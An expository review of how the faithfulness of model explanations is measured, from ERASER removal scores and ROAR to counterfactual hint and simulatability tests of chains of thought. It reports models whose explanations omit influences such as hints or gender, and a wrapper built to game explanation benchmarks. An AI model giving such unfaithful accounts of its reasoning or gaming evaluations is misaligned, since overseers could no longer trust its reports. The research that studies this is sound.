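The standard measures for text come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. Let $s(x)$ be the probability that a model gives to the class it predicts for the text $x$. If $x_R$ is the rationale alone and $x_{\setminus R}$ is the text without it, then

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x_R), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus R}).$$

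Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being negative, and its rationale is "a dreadful script". The probability falls to 0.85 when the model is given only those words, and to 0.30 when it is given the review without them. Sufficiency is the first drop, 0.05, and comprehensiveness is the second, 0.60. A low sufficiency score is better, despite the name, because it means that removing the rest of the text barely lowered the probability.

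These scores show that the phrase is enough for nearly the same prediction and that the rest of the review is not. The model may not have needed every word of the phrase, since "dreadful" alone might have produced 0.84. The scores also don't show how the model combined the words.

Longer rationales tend to score better, and the whole text always has a perfect sufficiency of 0, so a fair comparison needs rationales of equal length. For methods that rank words, DeYoung and colleagues average each measure over rationales containing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens. The masking scores for B-cos networks were comprehensiveness scores averaged in a similar way. DeYoung and colleagues score a random ranking as a control. The table gives their results for film reviews and for FEVER, a task of checking claims against source texts.

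| Ranking | Reviews: comprehensiveness | Reviews: sufficiency | FEVER: comprehensiveness | FEVER: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 |

These numbers need to be compared with the control, a random ranking. Attention clearly beats it on film reviews, but the two are practically the same on FEVER. LIME's lead on both tasks is less impressive than it looks because LIME fits a simple model to the network's responses to altered copies of the text, and the test relies on the same kind of alteration.

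DeYoung and colleagues did not apply these measures to selection models, which they regarded as faithful by construction. The classifier in these models receives only the rationale, so the rationale's sufficiency score is always 0, even when it merely encodes the label, like the violet node in the coloured graphs. This perfect score is therefore no evidence against label encoding.

### When two words do the same work

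Suppose another review contains both "dreadful" and "unwatchable", and the model again gives a probability of 0.90 that it is negative. Removing either word alone lowers the probability to 0.88, but removing both lowers it to 0.30. A rationale that names only one of the words therefore has a comprehensiveness of 0.02, which makes that word seem unimportant even though the model uses both. This violates the linearity assumption, because each word's contribution depends on whether the other is present.

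The measure can still give the right answer if the rationale contains both words, since comprehensiveness is then 0.60. But a low score for a short rationale is ambiguous. Those words may not have affected the prediction, or the rest of the input may have been enough to support the same prediction without them. Sufficiency helps to distinguish these cases. If "dreadful" alone produces a probability of 0.85, the model can clearly use that word as evidence.

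Weights make a more exact claim than a rationale, because they predict how far the output will move. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, test that claim with a measure called infidelity:

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^{\mathsf T}\phi - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $f$ is the model's output, $\phi$ is the list of weights, and $I$ is a change subtracted from the input, drawn at random from a set the evaluator chooses. The weights predict that the output will fall by $I^{\mathsf T}\phi$, and it actually falls by $f(x) - f(x-I)$. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the two, so lower is better.

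In the example, an evaluator might remove "dreadful", "unwatchable" or both, each a third of the time. The table compares two sets of weights.

| Removed | Actual fall | Predicted by weights of 0.30 each | Predicted by weights of 0.02 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dreadful" | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| "unwatchable" | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Infidelity | | 0.052 | 0.105 |

The best weights are about 0.21 each and give an infidelity of 0.035. No pair of weights can reach 0, because adding two fixed numbers can't reproduce what this model does.

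The result depends heavily on which changes the evaluator chooses. If the test removes only one word at a time, weights of 0.02 for each word get a perfect score. If it always removes both, any two weights that add up to 0.60 get a perfect score, including 0.60 for "dreadful" and 0 for "unwatchable". Yeh and colleagues prove that several well-known explanation methods are each optimal for some choice of changes. One is the Shapley value, which averages a word's effect over every order in which the words could be removed. Here, removing "dreadful" lowers the probability by 0.02 if it is removed first and by 0.58 if it is removed second, so its Shapley value is 0.30.

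The choice of which inputs to set to 0 also determines whether infidelity detects the flaw in the rival explanation of $F = x_1 + 3x_2$ from the discussion of weights, which gave $x_2$ no credit. Setting only $x_2$ to 0 lowers $F$ by 6, but the rival predicts no change, so the squared error is 36. Setting both inputs to 0 produces no error, because the rival correctly predicts the total fall of 7.

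### Inputs the model has never seen

All these measures test the model on inputs it would not normally receive. A review with its main complaint cut out may no longer be grammatical, and a photograph with most of its pixels painted grey is unlike anything in the training data. If the prediction changes, the cause may be the missing evidence or just that the remaining input is unusual.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a network can lose because altered images are unlike those it was trained on. Their network classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for classification had therefore survived,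 but the original network couldn't use it in that form.

"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" also used a small dataset with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the answer, and ranked the inputs in exactly the wrong order. Removing inputs in that order without retraining the model quickly reduced its accuracy, so the worst possible explanation looked like a good one.

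The same problem occurs with graphs. In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) fed graph networks only the part of each graph that an explanation had marked. A network that recognised toxic molecules could class their toxic fragments as non-toxic when it received them alone. On one artificial dataset, a random choice of edges scored best of all the explanations compared. The network might not have relied on the pattern its designers intended, but the test would still be flawed, because a random choice contains no information about the network.

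Comparing the results with random deletions only partly solves the problem. Random deletions also produce strange inputs, but some deletions are more disruptive than others for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Researchers have therefore tried to make the altered inputs less strange to the model, either by changing the model or by changing what replaces the deleted parts.

### Retraining after removal

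Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which replaces the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest, in both the training and the test images, and trains new networks from scratch on the altered images. Removing the pixels ranked highest by a good method should lower accuracy more than removing random pixels. On the artificial data, ROAR correctly showed that the reversed ranking was poor, because accuracy stayed level until the informative inputs began to be removed. On photographs, the basic methods they tested did no better than random removal, and only some methods that combine many noisy estimates did clearly better.

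The procedure requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues generated 540 modified datasets and repeated the training five times for each. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used 120 training runs to compare eight methods at five removal levels, with three runs each, and reported no ROAR results for ImageNet because the procedure needs so many runs. Amara and colleagues reduce the computation for graphs by continuing to train the existing network instead of starting again.

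A more basic problem is that the retrained network is not the one that made the prediction. Hooker and colleagues admit this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original network too. This is plausible, but a correct explanation can still score badly. Suppose "dreadful" and "unwatchable" always occur together, and a network uses only "dreadful". A faithful explanation names that word, but when it is removed, a new network learns to use "unwatchable" and does just as well, so the explanation scores badly on ROAR. Hooker and colleagues recommend testing at several removal levels, so that a sudden drop in accuracy reveals such redundancy, but the drop is still evidence about the data, not the original network. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their general account of faithfulness measures because it alters the model, whereas the other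 measures compare a fixed model's responses.

The opposite error also occurs. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023, latest version 2026) improved ROAR scores by blurring the explanations. Blurring uses only the explanation, so it cannot add information about the network. Yet blurred explanations caused a larger drop in accuracy than the originals in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 under a later variant of ROAR meant to correct some of its faults.

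They attribute this to the shape of the removed region. On photographs of birds, removing half the pixels at random left a retrained network with 71.0% accuracy, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left it with 28.2%. Neither choice of pixels depends on the network. Scattered pixels are easy to infer from their neighbours, but a rectangle can remove the whole bird. Yeh and colleagues had already preferred removing square patches for the same reason.

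Song and colleagues also give a two-input example in which the answer always equals the first input. One explanation identifies the input the model relies on, which is sometimes the second. Another explanation is constant and is always the first input. The constant explanation gives no information about the model, but it gets the better ROAR score because removing the first input always removes the answer.

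### Filling the gap with something likely

An evaluator can leave the model unchanged and fill the gap with plausible content. Yeh and colleagues partly allow for this, since their method can replace an input with several alternative values, or with one value plus random noise, and average the results. For text, a language model could fill the gap in "The script was ___" with words such as "clever", "predictable" or "weak", and the test would average the classifier's responses to the resulting sentences.

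The same classifier then reads ordinary sentences. But the result depends on the model that supplies the replacement words, and those words can restore the evidence that was removed. If the rest of the review is hostile, most of the likely words will be hostile too. A classifier that relied entirely on "dreadful" might move only from 0.90 to 0.86, because "awful" and "terrible" have the same effect on it. The test therefore measures what the word adds to what its context already implies, which may be useful to know but isn't the same as how much the classifier relied on the word. Each explanation also needs many more predictions than a single deletion would.

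### Training the model to expect gaps

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) train RoBERTa on inputs with missing words so that such inputs are normal for it. RoBERTa is a language model that first learned by predicting words hidden behind a mask symbol. Such models usually train with about 12% or 15% of the words hidden, while a removal test may hide up to 100%. Further training for a particular task can also erase what the model learned about the symbol.

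Their remedy is to mask tokens in half of each training batch and leave the other half intact. In each masked text, they hide a randomly chosen share of the tokens, from 0% to 100%. They report no loss of performance on intact texts across 16 datasets. Training takes about twice as many passes through the data. On two artificial reasoning tasks, the larger of their two models sometimes failed to train properly.

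Madsen and colleagues check in two ways whether masked texts have really become familiar to the model. The first is to mask every word, which leaves only the length of the text. A model should then do at least as well as one that always gives the most common answer, and only the models trained with masks do. The second check compares the network's internal activations on masked test texts with those on randomly masked validation texts, and calculates how surprising any difference would be. They repeat this check for every explanation method, because the words that an explanation picks out are not a random sample. With masked training, it detected almost no unfamiliar inputs. They acknowledge that finding no problem with such a check doesn't prove that there is none.

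The removal test masks the top-ranked tokens, recalculates the ranking for the remaining text, masks the next batch, and continues until every token is masked. Recalculating accounts for redundant words, because once "dreadful" is masked, "unwatchable" becomes important and is masked next. The score is how far performance falls below its level under random masking, averaged over all masking rates. The table gives scores in percentage points for SST, a dataset of sentences from film reviews. A signed ranking, unlike an unsigned one, separates words that support the prediction from words that oppose it.

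| Explanation method | Unsigned | Signed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 12.2 | – |
| Gradient times input | 7.1 | −3.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.7 | 31.8 |
| Masking one word at a time | 16.6 | 51.6 |
| Search for the best masking order | – | 56.4 |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that methods that use masking are the most faithful. The table supports this, but among the unsigned rankings the advantage is only a few points, and much of the gap between 12.2 and 51.6 comes from the sign. Removing words in the order of a signed ranking can take away all the support for one answer and so push the model into giving the other. Masking one word at a time also measures nearly the same thing as the test. The search looks for the order with the highest score, so its 56.4 is close to a ceiling for the measure and isn't independent evidence that the explanation is faithful.

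This approach tests the model that makes the predictions, as long as the developer deploys the version trained with masks. Nobody can apply it to a model already in use without replacing that model. In their position paper, Madsen and colleagues present it as a change of aim, from models that are inherently explainable to models whose explanations are easy to measure.

It is harder to apply to current chat models, which learned by predicting the next word and don't normally have a mask symbol. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar suggest adding one during training, or telling the model that parts of the text are redacted. A model may react to that notice as well as to the missing words, which would distort the measurement, as would the refusals that Herrewijnen and colleagues (2026) warn about. The B-cos tests also used a small model, so all of these scores are weak evidence of how a removal test would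 turn out on a large chat model.

### Raising the score without changing the explanation

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* exploits the fact that altered inputs look unusual. It wraps an ordinary classifier with a second network that identifies the type of input. For intact text, the combined model returns the original classifier's prediction. If the text consists only of a rationale for some class, the model gives that class a probability of 1, and if such a rationale has been removed, it gives the class a probability of 0. With two classes, the second network has to distinguish five kinds of text, which it did with about 85% to 94% accuracy on film reviews.

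Wrapping the model left its F1 score on intact film reviews at 92.4% and its explanations essentially unchanged. The comprehensiveness of its attention-based explanations rose from 0.18 to 0.89. For rationales made of random words, comprehensiveness rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above the 0.38 that LIME achieved on the unwrapped model. Sufficiency changed much less, because the classifier was already fairly confident when given only the rationale.

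Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness leaves $s(x_R) - s(x_{\setminus R})$, which can't exceed 1. The difference is 0.55 in the dreadful script example. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the wrapper raised it for LIME from 0.16 to 1.00, so a developer who looked only at the benchmark would conclude that the explanations had become perfect.

Few developers would build such a wrapper by accident, but training a model to score well on these measures rewards the same behaviour, which is to respond strongly to texts with gaps while treating intact texts as before. Comparing several explanations of one fixed model is safer than comparing different models, because a fixed model cannot adapt to the test.

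The wrapped model does give a probability near 0 when the rationale is missing, so its scores describe that behaviour accurately. The mistake is to assume that this behaviour shows how the model handled the intact review. A removal test cannot check that assumption, and masked training makes it more reasonable without guaranteeing it. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar compare their procedure to teaching a model two tasks, one with intact texts and one with masked texts, and a network that learns two tasks may solve them in different ways.

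## Counterfactual tests of written explanations

A language model can explain its answer in sentences, which can express what highlighted words can't, such as how two facts combine or what background knowledge the answer relies on. Removal tests don't suit these explanations because many of their words never appear in the input. The usual alternative is to change the input, see whether and how the model's answer changes, and compare the result with the explanation.

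### Why the text has no fixed connection to the answer

Some models answer first and explain afterwards. Others write out their reasoning and then answer, a format known as chain of thought. With input $x$, answer $y$ and explanation $e$, the two orders are

$$\text{answer first: } y \sim p(y \mid x),\quad e \sim p(e \mid x, y), \qquad \text{explanation first: } e \sim p(e \mid x),\quad y \sim p(y \mid x, e).$$

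When a network gives its answer before its explanation, the explanation can't have influenced the answer, and nothing in the design makes the network describe the computation it has just carried out. In their position paper, Madsen and colleagues note that the network could in principle draw on all of that computation, since the same weights produce both the answer and the explanation. But its training examples show how people think such explanations should look, and people can't see how the network works, so the training rewards explanations that seem plausible to people.

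A chain of thought can influence the answer, but the answer can also depend directly on $x$. Unlike the classifier in a selection model, the network still has access to the whole question when it answers, so the word "portable" on an X-ray could determine the diagnosis even when the chain of thought is only about the lung.

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes causal faithfulness, where the answer depends on the reasoning text, from explanatory faithfulness, where the text reflects what the decision was based on. Reasoning could be causally faithful without being explanatorily faithful if the model used words in ways that people don't. Researchers study causal faithfulness by truncating, corrupting or unlearning steps in the model's own reasoning. The tests below concern explanatory faithfulness.

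### Inserting a word and looking for it in the explanation

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the mention test. An evaluator inserts a word or short phrase into the input. If the insertion changes the answer, the explanation of the new answer should mention the inserted text.

One test input describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument. The model's task was to classify whether this description entails, contradicts or leaves open the statement "A tall person in a suit". Its output was that the description leaves the statement open, with the explanation that not all men are tall. Adding "blue" before "suit" changed the output to "contradiction", which is correct because the suit is black, but the new explanation was "A man is not a tall person". This explanation is unfaithful under this test because it doesn't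 mention the colour that changed the answer.

Atanasova and colleagues trained a separate network to find insertions that would change the answer, and they also inserted random adjectives and adverbs. With each method, they tried four candidates at each of four positions. They tested four kinds of model, all built from T5-base, a small language model. The models used either one network or two to produce the answer and the explanation, and generated the explanation either with or without access to the answer. The table gives the range across the four kinds, with both insertion methods combined.

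| Dataset | Inputs whose answer changed | Changed answers with no mention | No mention, as a share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
| CoS-E (common-sense questions) | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |
| ComVE (which sentence defies common sense?) | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |

The test searches for failures, so these figures don't estimate how often explanations are unfaithful in ordinary use. Atanasova and colleagues point out that trying more insertions could find more failures. The comparison between the four kinds of model is more informative. None was consistently more faithful than the others, so writing the explanation before the answer did not clearly improve faithfulness.

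Their other test turns the explanation into a new input. In one example, the input was a long description of people talking outside a building, and the model's output was that it left open whether they were having a chat before going in to work. The generated explanation was that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. But when the input was only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", the model labeled the second sentence as following from the first. The stated reason was therefore not enough to produce the original answer, much as a rationale can fail a sufficiency test. The test found such failures for 8–10% of all e-SNLI inputs and 23–40% of ComVE inputs. It relies on explanations that follow a template, and it could rebuild fewer than half of the e-SNLI inputs.

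### Weighing mentions by the size of the effect

A model could pass the mention test every time by copying the whole input into its explanation, so Siegel and colleagues argue that a useful explanation must also leave out words that had little effect. They also object to counting only changes of answer, because a word that raises an answer's probability from 49% to 51% can change the model's answer, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% may not, despite its far larger effect.

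They measure the effect of an insertion by the total variation distance between the model's probabilities before and after it:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |P_k - Q_k|.$$

In one example, the text is "Three people are riding a carriage pulled by four horses" and the statement is "The horses are scrawny". Llama 2 70B, an open language model, gave a probability of 75.0% that the text leaves the matter open and 23.6% that it contradicts the statement. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" changed these to 4.9% and 94.4%. The distance is half the sum of the two changes, 70.1 and 70.8 percentage points, or about 0.70. The model explained that the horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny. This explanation passes the original test because the answer changed and the explanation mentions the inserted word.

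Testing whether the model mentions influential words more often than others requires more than one case. The correlational counterfactual test (CCT) is the correlation between the distance and a variable that is 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and 0 if it does not. The table shows the calculation for five of the examples Siegel and colleagues print.

| Inserted word | Distance | Answer changed | Mentioned |
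|---|---|---|---|
| "takeout" (person) | 0.92 | yes | yes |
| "joyous" (horses) | 0.70 | yes | yes |
| "corrupt" (father and son) | 0.07 | no | no |
| "shaky" (man) | 0.02 | no | no |
| "badly" (eats his food) | 0.02 | no | yes |

The correlation for these five cases is 0.64. It would be higher if the model had not repeated "badly", which hardly affected its answer. If it had repeated all five words, its mentions would not indicate which words affected its answer more, and its score would be 0, the level of chance.

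Siegel and colleagues inserted random words into examples from their full datasets and kept the 20% of results that another language model judged most sensible. When Llama 2 70B gave its answer before its explanation, it failed to mention 29.3% of the words that changed its answer on e-SNLI and 24.1% on ECQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. The ECQA explanations therefore do better on the original test, but their CCT was only 0.083, compared with 0.411 on e-SNLI. ECQA explanations repeat so much of the question that they mention most inserted words, whether or not those words influenced the prediction. Placing the explanation first lowered the CCT on both datasets but raised it on ComVE, from 0.172 to 0.238.

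*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) simplifies the measure by recording only whether the answer changed. This version, the phi-CCT, gives 0.67 for the five cases above and accounts for most of the variation in the original CCT. The paper proves that a strategy with no information about which words are influential has an expected score of at most 0.

Both versions of the test establish only that the word affected the prediction and that the explanation contains it. They don't check what the explanation claims about the word. In the carriage example, the explanation is illogical because a joyous horse can still be scrawny, but it might be faithful if the network treats "joyous" as the opposite of "scrawny".

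### Changing concepts instead of words

Random adjectives and adverbs are a narrow sample of what might influence an answer. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) tests concepts, such as a patient's age, which may take several words to express. For each concept in a question, it compares the concept's causal effect on the model's answer with the probability that the model's explanation presents the concept as an influence. The question's faithfulness score is how well the effects and probabilities align across its concepts, and a dataset's score is the average over its questions.

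Suppose changing a patient's age has a large effect on a model's diagnosis, changing the patient's sex has a moderate effect, and changing the blood pressure has almost none. If the explanations usually credit age and blood pressure but never mention sex, the score will be low because they leave out a real influence and credit a factor that had almost no effect. Because the measure uses probabilities, it can also handle a model whose explanation varies from one run to the next.

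It is hard to change one concept without disturbing the rest. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) applied this procedure to breast cancer records in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, and it produced medically inconsistent patients. A model's response to such patients may be poor evidence of how it responds to real ones. Deleting words in removal tests causes the same problem.

### Hints and reasoning models

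In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues applied the mention test to chains of thought, using hints instead of inserted adjectives. In one version the prompt suggests an answer, and in another the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt is option A. They also edited questions to invite a stereotyped answer. A chain of thought fails the test if the hint changes the model's answer but the chain doesn't mention the hint.

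Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, illustrate the idea with an arithmetic problem. A model is asked whether 3! is 3 or 6. Without a hint, it multiplies 1, 2 and 3 and answers 6. If the user suggests 3, it writes that 3! = 3 and answers 3. The user's suggestion caused the mistake, but the written explanation presents the answer as the result of arithmetic.

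Yanda Chen and colleagues reported hint experiments on reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Like Atanasova's test, theirs scores only the cases in which the insertion changed the answer. Such tests become less informative as models learn to resist hints. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes the problem for models that answer questions about images. Its basic score is

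$$1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta_i\,(1 - M_i),$$

where $\Delta_i$ is 1 if the answer changed and $M_i$ is 1 if the explanation mentions the change to the input. If only 20 of 1,000 edits change the answer and the model mentions none of them, it scores 0.98 despite failing every time it could have failed. The paper therefore also reports the share of changed answers that come with a mention, which would be 0 here. That share is a fairer measure, but with only 20 cases each one moves it by five percentage points.

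For this reason, Mayne and colleagues consider these tests unsuitable for the strongest models. They quote the documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, in which Anthropic says it has no viable dedicated evaluations of whether the model's reasoning is faithful. The evidence is also uneven across developers. *Lie to Me* (2026) observes that earlier evaluations covered almost only proprietary models or a single open family, usually DeepSeek, and sets out to test a much wider range of open reasoning models. It also cites a finding that unfaithful chains of thought tend to be longer, so a long chain is not evidence of full disclosure.

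### What a failed mention test proves

Atanasova and colleagues concede that an explanation may leave out the inserted word and still correctly report other factors behind the answer. No short explanation can list everything the answer depended on. In the blue suit example, the word "suit" also mattered, but nobody would object if the explanation left it out.

However, "blue" explains why the model changed its answer to "contradiction". Someone checking a model for racial bias would be badly misled by an explanation that left out race, even if every factor it named was real. The correlational tests also answer part of the objection, because they don't penalize any single omission and measure only whether the model mentions influential words more often than others. If it doesn't, readers can learn nothing about a word's influence from its omission.

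Another objection is that the insertion may change how the model reasons. An odd adverb might lead the model to base its new answer on a different part of the sentence. Atanasova and colleagues assume that this is rare, especially for insertions, but did not test it. They also argue that the explanation should mention the insertion anyway, because adding it changed the answer. This seems right if the purpose is to find out what can change the model's answer. But the test could then reject an explanation that accurately gives the immediate basis of the new answer. The test also checks the explanation of the edited input, so its result is only indirect evidence about the explanation of the original.

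Parcalabescu and Frank add that a model may be unable to detect the hint that influenced it, and so can't be expected to report it. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. They asked two models with about 8 billion parameters whether inserting a random word had changed their answer. The correlation between the models' replies and the truth was −0.013 for Llama 3.1 and 0.110 for Qwen3. When such a model fails to report an influence, it seems more likely to be failing to detect it than hiding it, but the explanation would still misinform a reader who relied on it.

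Parcalabescu and Frank's main objection is that all these tests measure self-consistency, since they compare one output with another and never examine the process inside the network. The parts of the network that produce the answer and the explanation might not share parameters, yet their outputs could agree. Consistency would therefore be necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

Siegel and colleagues reply that changing an input and observing the answer does reveal part of the model's reasoning, because it shows whether the answer depends on that input in that context. An explanation can then be judged by whether it reflects this dependence. They add that looking inside a network doesn't guarantee a better test. One method for detecting a model's knowledge from its internal activations picked up unrelated features in many cases.

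The two positions are compatible if the claim is limited to what the answer depended on. In the carriage example, the change from 23.6% to 94.4% proves that "joyous" mattered, and an explanation to the contrary would be wrong about the model as well as inconsistent. But the test can't distinguish a network that contrasted joy with thinness, as described in the explanation, from one that responded to any unexpected word. Parcalabescu and Frank are right that passing the test is not enough to support claims about how the network reached its answer.

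Their own measure, CC-SHAP, uses Shapley values to compute how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two sets of contributions. They don't claim that it measures faithfulness either. An explanation could draw on the right words and still say something false about them. When they ran existing tests and CC-SHAP on 11 open models and five tasks, the tests gave different results for the same models and data. CC-SHAP agreed most with the insertion test.

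### Whether an explanation helps someone predict the model

The prediction test checks whether a reader can use an explanation to predict how the model behaves, a property called simulatability. It doesn't require a search for particular words. Someone who reads that joyous horses are not scrawny should expect the model to answer "contradiction" for cheerful horses too. The explanation was useful if the model gives that answer, and misleading if it answers that the text leaves the matter open.

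Mayne and colleagues made the test measurable with other language models as the readers. A predictor sees a question, the tested model's answer and a related question, and guesses how the tested model will answer the related question. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is

$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}},$$

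where $A$ is the share of correct guesses. If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, and the NSG is 30%. A score of 100% means perfect prediction, 0 means that the explanation didn't help, and a negative score means that it made the guesses worse. Since the predictor already knows the original answer, an explanation gains nothing by merely revealing it.

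The study used seven public datasets, on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Each supplied 1,000 pairs of questions, with at most two features differing within a pair, such as a patient's age and cholesterol. To keep the related questions realistic, the study took them from the datasets instead of creating them by inserting words. Five predictor models guessed the answers of 18 tested models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families.

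Explanations raised accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%). In the Qwen3 family, the gain grew steadily with model size, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend. The dataset mattered at least as much as the model. The average NSG was 42.8% on the diabetes dataset and only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas.

If a model answers the same question inconsistently, no explanation can make its answers fully predictable. To estimate this limit, Mayne and colleagues calculated the NSG of an ideal predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer. The ideal predictor scored 77.8% for Qwen3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, while the actual scores were about 35% for both. Inconsistency therefore accounts for less than half of the gap between the actual scores and 100%.

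They also counted explanations that led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen3 model and 12.9% for the smallest Gemma 3 model. For the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models they list, it was between 5.8% and 8.8%, with the strongest at about 7%. This count is strict because it excludes explanations that misled only four of the five predictors. But some of these cases may have occurred because the model happened to answer the related question in an unusual way.

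GPT-5.2 gave one such explanation when choosing whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, on the principle that one should not take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the men and women were swapped, the same principle still required the car to continue, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Its answer evidently depended on gender, which its explanation left out.

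This pattern was unusual. On the income data, changes in education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, but changes in sex, race or age did not. Mayne and colleagues conclude that most failures reflect the difficulty of describing how a model weighs the features most relevant to the task, rather than an attempt to hide social bias. That is a reasonable interpretation of the income data, but a 7% failure rate would still be serious in a hospital or a court. The researchers warn that an average can't provide the assurance safety-critical uses need.

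### How an explanation can help without describing the computation

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The table compares the NSG for the original and replacement explanations, averaged over the top three models in each family.

| Tested family | Model's own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference (percentage points) |
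|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The model's own explanation did better in every family, even though some of the other explanations came from stronger models. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But explanations from other models, which were given only the question and answer, achieved 88% to 95% of the same gain, so most of the headline result would remain without any such knowledge. Only the difference is evidence that a model's explanation draws on its own computation. The rest of the gain could still come from true explanations, because models trained on similar data may reason in similar ways, and a good guess about one could then correctly describe another.

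Even that difference does not have to come from a description of the reasoning. A model might write more hesitantly when it was close to giving a different answer, and a predictor could learn from the tone that a small change to the input is likely to reverse the answer. The explanation would then help even if its stated reasons were wrong.

Correlated features can also let a false explanation pass these tests. Suppose a network detects pneumonia from the printed word "portable" but outputs the explanation that the patient seemed too ill to leave bed. If staff use portable machines only for such patients, the explanation will accurately predict the network's answers on ordinary X-rays. It would fail only if someone erased the word or printed it on a healthy patient's image, and real records may contain no such images. Mayne and colleagues chose realistic questions because artificial ones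 can cause unusual behaviour, but realistic questions make it harder to separate causes that usually occur together. High simulatability on real data is therefore stronger evidence of what the model will do on similar data than of why it does it.

### Training models to name what influenced them

Developers can also use the results of mention tests to train models. Cheah and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B through reinforcement learning, in which a model generates outputs and learns to produce more of the kind that earn a reward. In their example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model's answer is that Jordan wants to be helpful. If inserting "secretly" changes the answer to taking credit, the model receives a reward of 1 for an explanation that mentions the word. If the answer stays the same, it receives 1 for leaving the word out.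 Otherwise, the reward is 0.

Half of the insertions changed the answer and half did not, so a model that always or never mentioned them would earn 0.5 on average and have a phi-CCT of 0. The phi-CCT started near 0. Training raised it to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen on random insertions, and to 0.664 and 0.607 on hints such as a teacher's supposed opinion. The figures for hints may be unreliable, because the paper gives the same pair for a different experiment, in which the models learned to answer yes or no when asked whether a hint had changed their answer.

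The other experiment shows that detecting an influence and reporting it are separate skills. After supervised training on random insertions, the correlation between the models' yes-or-no replies and the truth rose to 0.537 for Llama and 0.552 for Qwen. But when these models had to explain their answers, they often still wrote that the inserted word had no effect.

Training a model on a test weakens the test as evidence, just as the wrapped classifier weakened removal tests. Before such training, a high phi-CCT would suggest that a model's explanations generally track what influences it. Afterwards, it may show only that the model has learned a habit for one kind of insertion. The transfer results suggest that much of the improvement is this narrow. The skill carried over to new datasets with the same kind of insertion, but Llama trained on random words scored only 0.178 on hints. Qwen showed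 no such transfer, and training on hints did not help with random words. Cheah and colleagues take the 0.178 to suggest that Llama learned something more abstract. That is possible, but a result from one model in one direction is weak evidence.

The answers may also have changed to suit the explanations. The labels marking which insertions were influential came from the model before training and were never updated. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain could come from the trained model's decisions moving closer to those labels. The paper is inconsistent about whether the final scores use decisions from before or after training. If the scores use the earlier decisions, they measure how well the new explanations describe the old model.

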